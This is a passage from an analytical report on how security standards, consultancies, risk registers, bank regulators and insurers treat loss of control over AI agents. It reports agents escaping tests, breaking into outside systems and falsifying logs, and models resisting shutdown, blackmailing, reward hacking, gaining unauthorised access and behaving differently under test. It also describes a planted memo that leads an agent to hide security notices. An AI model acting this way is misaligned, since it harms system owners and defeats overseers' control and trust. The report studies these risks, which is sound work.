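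Snyk also wants companies to give each agent a machine-readable statement of what it should be doing, which other software enforces. In its fictional example, an indexing agent reads a planted memo and gradually starts to hide security notices that few people open. Every action is within the agent's permissions, so access checks find nothing. Snyk admits that most companies cannot yet write such statements. This is some evidence against the idea that each profession treats loss of control as a need for what it already sells, although Snyk is a security vendor and could sell the missing tools later.

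OWASP has also moved towards enforcement. In September 2026, it announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation, and described it as extending OWASP's guidance towards restrictions that operate while an agent is running (OWASP, 2026).

### The insider-threat analogy

An insider threat is a person who has legitimate access to an organisation and harms it, such as an employee who steals customer records. Sotiropoulos advises security teams to treat unusual agent behaviour as they would an insider threat.

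Comparing an agent to an insider implies that a trusted actor may work against its owner. Keeping strangers out does not help against an insider, so organisations divide duties, restrict access, watch for odd behaviour and withdraw credentials quickly. They can apply all four measures to an agent without first deciding whether it has intentions.

Much of the rest of insider security does not transfer:

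- Background checks depend on a person's past conduct. A company can test a model before using it, but the model may behave differently in a test, and a new version may have little history.
- Sanctions deter employees who fear dismissal or prison. Nobody can prosecute a model, and models in laboratory tests have acted to avoid shutdown, so the threat of it might encourage concealment.
- Motive helps investigators decide whom to watch, because debt or a grievance may precede a theft. An agent offers no such warning, or in Snyk's phrase, "no human cognitive cues".

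Dividing duties among copies of one model would provide less protection than dividing them among people. One accountant's dishonesty usually doesn't extend to the others, but a company may run hundreds of copies of a single model, all with the same fault.

In some respects agents are easier to supervise than employees. A company can record everything an agent does, confine it completely and run it through the same situation a thousand times, but the company could not lawfully or practically do any of this to its staff.

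The insider-threat analogy also assumes that the employer is the victim. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (August 2026) reported what it called Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, which happened after a man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant was working for its user, and the risk fell on someone else. An organisation runs an insider-threat programme to protect itself, so it has less reason to look for an agent that serves its owner too aggressively.

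### The AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. It contains 243 control objectives, each a result that a safeguard should achieve. Accompanying guidance covers model providers, application providers, companies that combine AI services for others, and customers.

The Alliance then based an assurance programme, STAR for AI, on the matrix. The programme has two levels (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). For Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire based on the matrix and publishes its answers in a public registry. For Level 2, it adds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and has its questionnaire scored.

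Both are mainly for buyers deciding whether to trust a supplier's AI service. They cover the service's security and governance, and a separate Catastrophic Risk Annex covers extreme cases. The Cloud Security Alliance's work on agents also tends to start from attackers. Its *Governing Non-Human Identities in Agentic Systems* sorts the dangers by the attacker's objective, such as turning an agent's legitimate access against the agent's own environment.

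Level 1 gives buyers a company's own account of itself, and Level 2 adds an outside check of how the company manages AI. Anthropic, which develops frontier models, and Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, had both posted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates by October 2025. The two companies differ greatly in their potential to cause catastrophic harm, but a buyer could not tell from a certificate alone whether either had examined that potential.

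### Whether security is the closest fit

Security methods fit loss of control better than internal control or management standards do, because security practitioners already assume an adversary that adapts. Where an auditor may take a clean test as evidence that a safeguard works, a security tester is more likely to ask whether an attacker could recognise the test or go around it. OWASP tells designers to assume that attackers using prompt injection will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model can then reach. The same design would restrict a model that ignored its instructions without any attacker involved.

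The counterargument is that security practitioners usually assume the adversary is outside the system. When OWASP launched its list of risks for agents, it emphasised "how attackers can subvert agent capabilities". Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list for language models, said in 2026 that security must assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled". This covers models that make mistakes or are deceived, but not obviously models that deceive their operators. NIST's draft cybersecurity profile for AI, by Megas and colleagues, has a similar gap. Its three focus areas cover AI as a system to protect, a tool for defenders and a weapon for attackers.

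The security company Trend Micro had noticed the gap in 2024, when it divided rogue AI into malicious, accidental and subverted types and observed that accidental cases often matched neither a catalogued attack nor an OWASP vulnerability. OWASP has since moved closer to this view. According to Cyber Security News, OWASP argued in a 2026 report that once a system has autonomy and tools, companies can no longer separate safety, where the system causes harm by itself, from security, where somebody exploits it.

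The counterargument is strong for detection and investigation, since a team that expects an intruder will look for one and may stop when it finds none. It is weaker for containment, because a database that requires a person's approval to delete records blocks unapproved deletions by both hijacked and misaligned agents.

OWASP describes the effects of excessive agency in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the traditional measures of harm to information and computer systems. A hospital can use these measures for a leaked patient file or a failed server, but they are poorly suited to comparing those harms with a disaster that affects people far beyond the hospital.

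## How consultancies and risk managers score it in a risk register

A risk manager who adds loss of control over AI to the risk register has to name the risk and score it alongside leaked files, lawsuits and failed servers. Consultancies supply many of the names, while the company's own staff assign most of the scores. The scores depend heavily on whether staff count harm to people outside the company.

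### The consultancies' categories

EY sells consulting as well as audits. EY's *How to control the three unique categories of agentic AI risk* (2026), a short guide for business leaders, sorts the risks specific to AI agents as follows:

- Lack of human oversight and accountability: harmful actions go unnoticed, staff trust the agent too much, and nobody is sure who answers for its decisions.
- AI goal misalignment: the agent pursues the wrong objectives.
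- Amplification errors: connected agents multiply each other's mistakes, or one failure sets off others.

An agent that acts against its instructions falls under EY's category of goal misalignment. EY's examples include reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how its operators measure success, and "veiled objectives", which are hidden aims that the designers never anticipated. EY therefore kept more of the 2023 warning than NIST or COSO did.

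EY's category is broad, however, and also covers people who move an agent to a new job without checking that it is suitable, and people who rely too much on an agent's rigid decisions. Its example of reward hacking is a fraud detector that flags every transaction to maximise its detection rate, which staff would probably notice within a day. A risk manager could enter this fault in the same row of the register as an agent with hidden aims. EY calls only amplification errors "catastrophic", so it attributes the worst outcomes to faults that spread rather than to an agent's goals.

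EY's remedies are more conventional than its categories. Before an agent acts, EY says, a company should limit its access, filter its outputs and test it. Once the agent is running, the company should set alerts for unusual behaviour and have trained staff who can pause, redirect or shut it down. Giving staff the authority to shut it down improves on COSO's profile for agents. But EY does not discuss whether these remedies would work on an agent that hid its objectives.

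*Putting new COSO GenAI internal controls guidance into practice*, a Deloitte article by Steele, Kovesdy and Hittner, lists the risks of generative AI as confident errors, drift and accumulating bias, manipulation through prompts, and "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without approval. The list has no obvious place for an agent that acts against instructions. A risk manager could call it manipulation if an attacker had tampered with the agent, or drift if its behaviour had changed gradually, but neither category fits an agent that had the wrong goal from the start. The list is short partly because the article is mainly about finance and accounting.

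EY and Deloitte both sell help with the problems they describe. EY's guide ends by offering teams that "help organizations govern agentic AI". Steele and colleagues report that only 21% of organisations have a mature way of governing autonomous agents, and then offer Deloitte's advice. This doesn't make the figure wrong, but selling such help gives consultancies a reason to prefer problems that a project can solve. A consultant can list a client's agents and write an escalation procedure, but can't sell proof that a frontier model has no hidden objective, because nobody knows how to produce it. Deloitte may, however, be unable to offer some services to companies it audits, since auditors must stay independent of their clients.

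Krebsz, a risk specialist who also works on AI for the United Nations, argues that companies tend to file AI under "emerging technology risk" and that their registers rarely list failures such as "autonomous escalation" explicitly. Krebsz sells a competing framework and a course on it, and the evidence is thin. In a survey of one conference audience, nobody said their firm had a "robust, reliable and resilient" approach to AI risk, but that is a demanding standard.

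Krebsz's framework includes an MIT taxonomy with entries for social and environmental harm and for AI system safety. But for directors, the framework describes AI risk in terms of investment returns, competitive position, regulation and reputation, and it makes the firm's survival and long-term profit the two main objectives of risk management. This part fits Michael Power's prediction well.

### An invented example

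Risk managers usually score a risk by rating its likelihood and its impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. They often plot the results on a risk matrix, a grid of 25 squares coloured from green to red. Each company decides what the numbers mean.

The company and figures in this example are invented. The company has $500 million of equity (what its shareholders would have left after it paid its debts) and runs AI agents on its clients' computer systems. In its risk register, a likelihood of 1 means a chance of up to 1% a year, and an impact of 5 means any loss above $100 million. Its risk manager compares a data leak with a loss-of-control event. For simplicity, the company bears the whole cost of the leak.

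| | Data leak | Loss-of-control event |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood × impact | 4 × 3 = 12 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Chance per year | 30% | 0.1% |
| Harm to everyone | $2 million | $100 billion |
| Expected yearly harm to everyone | $0.6 million | $100 million |
| Loss to the company | $2 million | $500 million |
| Expected yearly loss to the company | $0.6 million | $0.5 million |

The expected yearly cost of each risk is its chance multiplied by the loss it would cause. The leak ranks far above loss of control in the register, but only just above it when the company calculates its own expected losses. If the company counts harm to everyone, the expected cost of loss of control is about 167 times that of the leak.

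The difference arises because the company bears only part of the loss. In a $100 billion disaster, it would go bankrupt after losing its $500 million, and other people would bear the remaining $99.5 billion. Its accounts would show the same loss for a $600 million disaster.

The probability is the weakest number in the example. The next table keeps the harm at $100 billion and varies the chance:

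| Chance per year | Register score | Expected harm to everyone | Expected loss to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 5 | $1 million | $5,000 |
| 0.01% | 5 | $10 million | $50,000 |
| 0.1% | 5 | $100 million | $500,000 |
| 1% | 5 | $1 billion | $5 million |

The score stays at 5 while the expected harm grows a thousandfold. Loss of control outranks the leak in every row when everyone's losses are counted, but only in the last row when the company counts just its own. Within this range, whose losses are counted matters more than the probability, although people usually argue about the probability.

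The choice also affects what the company buys. Suppose a separate shutdown system costs $200,000 a year and halves the chance of loss of control. If that chance is 0.1%, the system saves the company an expected $250,000 a year and is worth buying. If it is 0.01%, the system saves the company only $25,000 a year, so a company that counts only its own losses won't buy it, even though it would reduce everyone's combined losses by an expected $5 million a year.

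The figures would be far too high for most companies. If 10,000 companies each had a 0.1% annual chance of causing $100 billion in harm, the world could expect ten such disasters a year, or one a decade if the chance were 0.001%. A furniture shop with a chatbot should use a much lower chance or a much smaller loss. The higher figures are more relevant to frontier developers and to companies whose agents can affect critical infrastructure. The size of the loss is more plausible than the probabilities, and falls within the range that Stix and colleagues estimated.

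### Criticism and defence of risk matrices

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made the best-known case against this method in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He showed mathematically that a matrix can give very different risks the same rating and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of risks. The results can be worse than random when frequent events are mild and rare ones are severe, as with data leaks and loss of control.

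The example contains both errors. The loss-of-control event is 50,000 times as harmful as the leak, but its impact score is only 5, compared with 3 for the leak. The top impact band also has no upper limit, so a loss of $101 million scores the same as human extinction. A risk with the lowest likelihood score, 1, can have a total score of at most 5 (1 × 5). If the company's directors see only risks that score 10 or more, they will never see a catastrophe rated that unlikely.

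Defenders reply that a matrix is meant to prioritise risks, not to measure them. IEC 31010, the guide to risk assessment techniques that accompanies ISO 31000, treats it as a screening tool for deciding which risks need closer analysis, earlier treatment or the attention of senior managers. On this view, nobody should read a score of 12 as 2.4 times as bad as a score of 5. The method is quick, it lets people from different departments take part, and it works well enough for risks of roughly similar size, such as leaks, outages and supplier failures.

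This is a good defence of using a matrix for routine risks, but not for loss of control, where the matrix gets the order of priority wrong. A company could keep its matrix and add a rule that every risk with an impact of 5 goes to the directors, whatever its likelihood. Frontier developers partly avoid the problem by setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which do not require an estimate of likelihood.

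Measuring risk in money has drawbacks too. A figure of $100 million looks precise even when the probability behind it is a guess. Expected cost also treats a certain loss of $500,000 as equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $500 million loss that bankrupts the company, and few directors would consider them equal. It is more honest to record a range, as in the second table, and to mark the likelihood as unknown. In a matrix, a likelihood of 1 may mean either that the company has good evidence the event is rare or that nobody knew how likely it was.

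Frequent reviews would help only partly. EY's *COSO 2026 and the governance shift in AI-enabled decision-making* advises chief risk officers to reassess AI after changes such as a model update or an increase in an agent's autonomy, rather than wait for the next scheduled review. It also tells them to check that the register covers AI that staff use informally. This advice is sensible and would catch many new risks. But if an update raised the chance of loss of control from 0.001% to 0.1%, the invented company would reassess the risk and record the same score.

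### What listed companies tell investors

Companies keep their risk registers private, but US law requires listed companies to tell investors about significant risks to the business. The share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025, according to *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (PR Newswire, 2026), a release from the business research group The Conference Board. An earlier count by The Conference Board (2025) put the 2025 figure at 72%, but it included only filings available by 15 August 2025, which probably explains the difference.

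The latest figures by category come from the earlier count, as reported by Fortune (2025):

| Risk disclosed | S&P 500 companies |
|---|---|
| Harm to reputation, all kinds | 38% |
| Failed or disappointing AI projects | 45 companies |
| AI that customers use directly | 42 companies |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 41 companies |
| Cybersecurity in general | 40 companies |
| Vendors and other third parties | 18 companies |
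| Data breaches | 17 companies |

Companies also mentioned privacy, AI inventing facts, competition and bias. None of the categories covers loss of control. The closest is perhaps customer-facing AI, but the worry there is an embarrassing public failure.

The rise from 12% to 83% is weaker evidence of concern than it looks, because The Conference Board used a broad definition of AI that includes robotics and ordinary automation, and lawyers often copy risk wording from other companies' filings. Disclosed AI expertise on boards has grown more slowly, from 1.5% of S&P 500 directors in 2021 to 2.7% by 2025. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) found a similar increase in disclosure after 2023 among S&P Europe 350 companies.

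### Anthropic's prospectus

A company whose product might escape control has more to disclose. Before Anthropic filed to sell shares, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* imagined how the company's lawyers might word the warning, starting with "no guarantee" that its products would not cause the collapse of civilisation. The real prospectus became public on 26 October 2026, and parts of it are nearly as severe.

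*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also warns that more autonomous systems might, through misalignment or attempts to preserve themselves, "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic uses its models to write code and do safety research, and it warns that misaligned behaviour there could lead to "models operating outside of our intended controls". This is in substance a warning about loss of control caused by misalignment.

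*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the prospectus also describes the problem as difficult to detect, because models are getting better at evading oversight and may work too fast for people to monitor. Some models, including Anthropic's own, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down. Four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests, although the company found no evidence that they had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

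These warnings are far more explicit than anything in the guidance from NIST, ISO or COSO, but it is harder to judge how much weight Anthropic gives them. Mills counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, against 15,600 in Meta's when it went public. But the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400, so length is a poor indicator of existential danger. Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary business difficulties.

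The prospectus usually ends these warnings with the effect on Anthropic. If models develop too fast for the company's safety measures, it lists safety incidents, "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" as consequences (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). A serious incident at another developer could also hurt Anthropic by damaging the industry's reputation and provoking strict regulation. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing includes little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus on those risks.

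Power's theory predicts this pattern, but securities law is a simpler explanation. Risk factors exist to tell investors what could reduce the value of their shares, so they describe harm to the company. Other developers write them the same way. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, warned in its filing about official inquiries into sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok. Although the people in the images were harmed first, Satter, Wang and Dastin report that the filing describes the possible results as lawsuits, liability and lost access to markets.

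Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Spread evenly over 20 years, a 10% chance is about 0.5% a year. On the invented company's register, that would get the lowest likelihood rating and a total score of 5.

### What US bank guidance requires

Banks have long checked the mathematical models they use to score credit or detect fraud, because a wrong or misused model can cause large losses. US regulators call this model risk management. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced its 2011 guidance on the practice jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's accompanying bulletin,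 *Model Risk Management* (2026).

Banks do not have to follow the guidance for other models either. It contains no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank for departing from it. Regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also planned to ask the public about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

The exclusion has a technical justification. The guidance defines a model as a method that turns data into "quantitative estimates", which validators can compare with what later happened. An agent that writes emails and moves money does not produce a single estimate to check. But novelty and rapid change are also reasons for a bank to want guidance, and an opinion article in American Banker complained that regulators had left bankers to work out agentic AI for themselves. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post from a software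 vendor, points out that the regulators say a bank's own risk management should guide its controls for any tool outside the guidance.

Bank examiners were nevertheless raising AI in routine inspections, according to a Reuters report relayed in June by PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, gave them a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). That month, state attorneys general also warned Congress that AI threatened the financial system. The federal agencies had excluded agents, and the attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction, Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports.

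The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework to help its examiners assess banks' everyday use of AI. Following an executive order, the OCC uses the term for everything it previously called artificial intelligence, including customer-service chatbots. The title is misleading to anyone who knows the scientific debate, where superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than people.

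In its framework, the OCC (2026) tells examiners not to treat AI as a "separate and distinct risk category" but to look at how it adds to existing risks, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. The framework has sixteen components, including human oversight, operational resilience, cybersecurity and testing, but none has loss of control in its title. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in its summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), that the framework sets no new expectations for banks.

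The OCC suggests that banks classify AI by its potential consequences, how much authority they have given it, and how closely people oversee it. This part of the OCC's approach avoids the main fault of the risk matrix, because none of these criteria is a probability and a bank could put an agent in a high-risk class without guessing how often it will fail. The OCC adds that a simple rule-based agent allowed to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The three criteria are a better guide to an agent's opportunity to do harm than the age or complexity of its technology.

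Recording AI risk under existing categories, such as operational or credit risk, assigns it to managers who already have staff and budgets to deal with it. But one event can affect several categories at once. If an agent made unauthorised payments, broke reporting rules and corrupted the records behind loan decisions, three managers might each record a moderate risk. The OCC does not require banks to add up their AI risk across categories, so a bank's directors might never see the combined loss.

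## How insurers price, limit and exclude AI losses

A fault in one widely used AI model could produce thousands of claims at once, and an insurer has to pay every valid one. It therefore can't ignore the combined cost, whereas a bank can record one AI failure under several kinds of risk without ever adding up the losses.

### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers prefer risks with four features:

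- Loss history: past claims show how often losses happen and how much they cost.
- Independence: one customer's loss does not make other customers' losses more likely.
- Bounded size: the insurer could afford the largest possible loss.
- Clear causation: investigators can establish what caused a loss, and therefore which policy should pay.

An insurer's total losses are less predictable when its customers' AI systems can fail together. In an invented example, an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because an AI system fails. It can expect to pay $10 million a year, whether or not the failures are linked. For one customer, the standard deviation, which measures how far losses typically vary from the average, is $1 million × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about $99,500. For all 1,000 customers, it is √1,000 times that, or about $3.1 million, if the failures are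 independent. If all the customers use one model and fail together, it is 1,000 times that, or about $99.5 million.

| | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | About $3 million | About $100 million |
| Typical year | About 10 claims | No claims |
| Bad year | More than 20 claims, less than once in 500 years | 1,000 claims, once in 100 years |

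An insurer would almost always be able to pay the claims with $20 million if customers' failures were independent, but it needs $1 billion if they share a model. If investors want a return of 8% a year on that money, each customer must pay about $11,600 a year in the independent case and $90,000 in the shared-model case, before administrative costs. Few companies would pay $90,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

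Insuring more customers would not solve the problem if they all use one shared model. The standard deviation of claims would stay at about ten times expected claims, whereas with 10,000 independent customers it would fall from about 31% of expected claims to 10%.

The market lies between these extremes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. If the 1,000 customers were divided evenly among three models that failed independently, the standard deviation would still be about $57 million.

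Insurers have no loss history for loss of control, a shared model could affect many customers at once, and the harm has no obvious upper limit. Causation is already hard to establish with ordinary agents. The Casualty Actuarial Society paper *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes an agent that deleted a Meta director's inbox, and notes that it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why.

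Insurers also have a formal test of whether a risk is insurable, with nine criteria, which the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied it to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, an insurers' think tank. They were most concerned about the size of possible losses and the difficulty of checking how customers use AI. They sorted the risks into seven categories, none specifically about loss of control: operational, cybersecurity and privacy, ethical, regulatory, reputational, workforce, and environmental and social.

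Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing up to about $50 billion, and almost none for larger ones, including "loss of control scenarios".

### Silent AI

"Silent AI" is cover that a policy provides without mentioning AI. If a company's liability policy pays for injuries to visitors and does not exclude AI, it may pay for an injury that an AI system caused. Trout and colleagues put more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents under silent cover as of March 2026. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents and would benefit if other insurers took this exposure seriously.

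Insurers had a similar problem with "silent cyber". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) recounts that about 20 years ago, insurers found that ordinary property and liability policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. They responded by excluding these losses and selling separate cyber policies. In 2019, the Lloyd's of London insurance market began requiring its members to state whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses.

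An incident in July 2026 showed that existing insurance wording is poorly suited to an AI system that escapes its restrictions. OpenAI's agents got out of a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company, apparently to steal the test answers. Rosanes reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that about 700 agents took part without human instructions and spent days developing tools to falsify their activity logs.

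Rosanes points out that most cyber policies cover an incident only if it involves an unauthorised person or malicious code that a person deployed. Hugging Face's insurer could argue that the incident involved neither. OpenAI's cover might depend on whether its policies define a "user" as an employee or contractor. Neither company had announced a claim, so these questions remained unsettled.

### The three endorsements

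The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for US insurers. It shares the initials ISO with the standards body behind ISO/IEC 42001 but is a different organisation. In January 2026 it introduced three endorsements, which are additions that change a standard policy:

| Endorsement | Policy it changes | Harm it excludes when it arises out of generative AI |
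|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

Commercial general liability insurance covers a business against many common claims by outsiders. "Personal and advertising injury" includes libel and some copyright claims. Products and completed operations insurance covers harm from goods a company has sold or work it has finished.

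For example, an AI agent that controls a warehouse's cooling system might let batteries overheat and start a fire that spreads to a neighbour's building. CG 40 47 would remove cover for the neighbour's claim, but CG 40 48 would not. The cooling system's manufacturer could also lose cover for the fire if its products policy included CG 35 08.

All three endorsements define generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by Big “I”, an association of US insurance agents. Trout and colleagues find this definition workable for an exclusion but note that it groups chatbots with agents that plan and act. It also doesn't distinguish between causes of failure, so an insurer could refuse a claim whether an agent evaded its restrictions or a chatbot put the wrong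 dosage in a leaflet.

W.R. Berkley wrote an exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies that applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* objects that a company could lose cover merely because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a complaint.

### How widely insurers use them

The ISO endorsements are optional. An insurer generally files a form with state regulators and can then decide which policies to add it to. Most available figures count filings, so they show that insurers want the option but not how many policies exclude AI.

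CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups had filed AI exclusions in 2026, most of them using the three ISO templates. The filers included Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, although AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. In September, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cited 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states. Despite the article's title, these records came from a review of state filings, not a count of policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO endorsements at Verisk, did not know in July how many insurers were adopting them.

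Regulators have rarely objected. CSIS cites press reports that they approved more than 80% of requests. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* gives an approval rate of just over 41%, with less than 1% refused. The lower figure covers filings from January to late April, so many may still have been awaiting a decision.

The Big “I” reports that insurers filed about 40% of the generative AI exclusions for umbrella and excess policies. These policies pay only after a company's ordinary cover runs out, so insurers were protecting themselves first against the largest losses.

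The market remained divided late in the year. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) found no clear standard, with most insurers still silent on AI. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most customers had not checked their cover, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if exclusions were too broad (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Verisk had meanwhile begun drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

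### Whether AI is a new kind of risk

Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, influence what those companies can afford to cover. Swiss Re, one of the largest, argued in 2026 that AI was "amplifying the risks we already know", according to *AI turbocharging old cyber threats, Swiss Re warns*. Criminals can use AI to find security weaknesses and write more convincing fraudulent emails, but insurers already cover hacking and fraud. Swiss Re added that AI-related cyber claims were still limited.

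Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, was more concerned about the models themselves. Its head of cyber security, Ed Pocock, said, "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." Rosanes (2026) explains in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* that ordinary benchmarks show what a model can do, but insurers need to know how often it fails and whether many customers' systems would fail together. Gallagher Re's main example was Anthropic's Mythos, a model that only selected partners could use.

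The two views are partly compatible, because Swiss Re was discussing cyber insurance and Gallagher Re was discussing how to evaluate models. Swiss Re's view fits attacks in which a criminal uses AI as a tool, but it fits the Hugging Face break-in less well because no person directed that attack. CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, also points out that AI can cause harm without an attacker while working as designed.

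The independent access that Gallagher Re proposes would help insurers measure ordinary errors. But some models behave differently when they detect a test, so an insurer could evaluate such a model thoroughly and still set the wrong price.

### Policies that cover AI failures

A small group of insurers sells explicit AI cover. CSIS and Big “I” describe these examples:

| Insurer or product | What it covers | Limit or restriction |
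|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | Performance below an agreed level | Customer and insurer agree the measure in advance |
| Armilla | Hallucinations, inaccuracies, underperformance and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
| Testudo | Harmful errors, copyright claims, defamation, injury, property damage and data disclosure | Does not cover AI developers |
| AXA XL's cyber endorsement | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies developing or deploying their own models |

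Munich Re's approach suits model drift, in which a model's performance worsens over time. If a fraud detector must catch 95% of test cases and later catches 90%, the insurer can measure the shortfall without knowing why it happened. The approach would not detect an agent that scored well while pursuing the wrong goal.

Discrimination claims usually fall under other types of insurance. CSIS reports that employment practices insurance still covers claims over biased AI hiring tools, although some insurers now add AI exclusions to those policies too. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that companies could be left with gaps in coverage as insurers narrow each type of policy separately.

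AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover to companies that use agents and pass an audit. It was already presenting insurance, audits and certification as one package when Fortune (2025) reported its launch. Its approach could cover misalignment, because Trout and colleagues list "alignment failures" such as scheming among the common ways agents fail. However, they also recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying model provider. This would protect insurers from linked claims but leave customers uninsured for those losses.

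According to Rosanes, no policy on sale was designed for agents that escape containment on the scale of the OpenAI incident. The limits are also low. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Developers pass some risk to customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, though the company separately protects customers against some intellectual property claims.

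### Whether an exclusion is a translation

An exclusion partly fits Callon's idea of translation, because the insurer turns a vague worry into a defined term and then withdraws cover for it. Lam defends exclusions, saying that without them underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". An explicit exclusion may also prompt customers to look for other cover, as happened with cyber insurance.

For loss of control, though, an exclusion is closer to a refusal. The ISO endorsements name a technology but not the hazard. They apply whether or not anyone can stop the system, so they give a company no reward for making sure somebody can. Trout and colleagues call exclusions a "healthy market correction" but also a "market exit, with no clear path to re-entry".

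An insurer that excludes AI losses is admitting that it cannot price them, which can be more honest than giving AI risk a low score in a risk register.

Insurers act on the concern when they attach conditions to cover. After the OpenAI incident, the law firm Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script* suggested asking customers what stops their agents from reaching systems outside their assigned task, and what their policies forbid autonomous systems to do. Companies that needed insurance would then have a financial reason to restrict their agents, much as OWASP recommends.

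### A federal backstop

The Center for Strategic and International Studies wants Congress to prepare a federal scheme for AI catastrophes too large for private insurers. Its model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made commercial nuclear power insurable. Under that law, private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry collectively pays up to about $13 billion more, and the government backs both.

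CSIS cites a similar outline for AI from Trout and colleagues, which combines about $500 million of private cover with an industry fund in the low tens of billions. If the fund held $20 billion, a $100 billion disaster would cost insurers $0.5 billion, AI companies $20 billion and taxpayers $79.5 billion. Victims would recover much more than if they could only claim against a bankrupt company with $500 million.

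CSIS proposes first building a national database of AI incidents, so that Congress has some loss data before it sets the amounts. In a related proposal, Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to require AI companies to buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must.

CSIS itself identifies the main weakness of the nuclear comparison. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, in known places and under one regulator, so officials can easily tell when an accident has happened and who is responsible. But companies have built AI models into millions of business processes, so CSIS wants the law to define in advance which model failures count, how large the losses must be and who decides. Unclear terms have already led to a long dispute in cyber insurance. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of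 war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion, and settled only in 2024.

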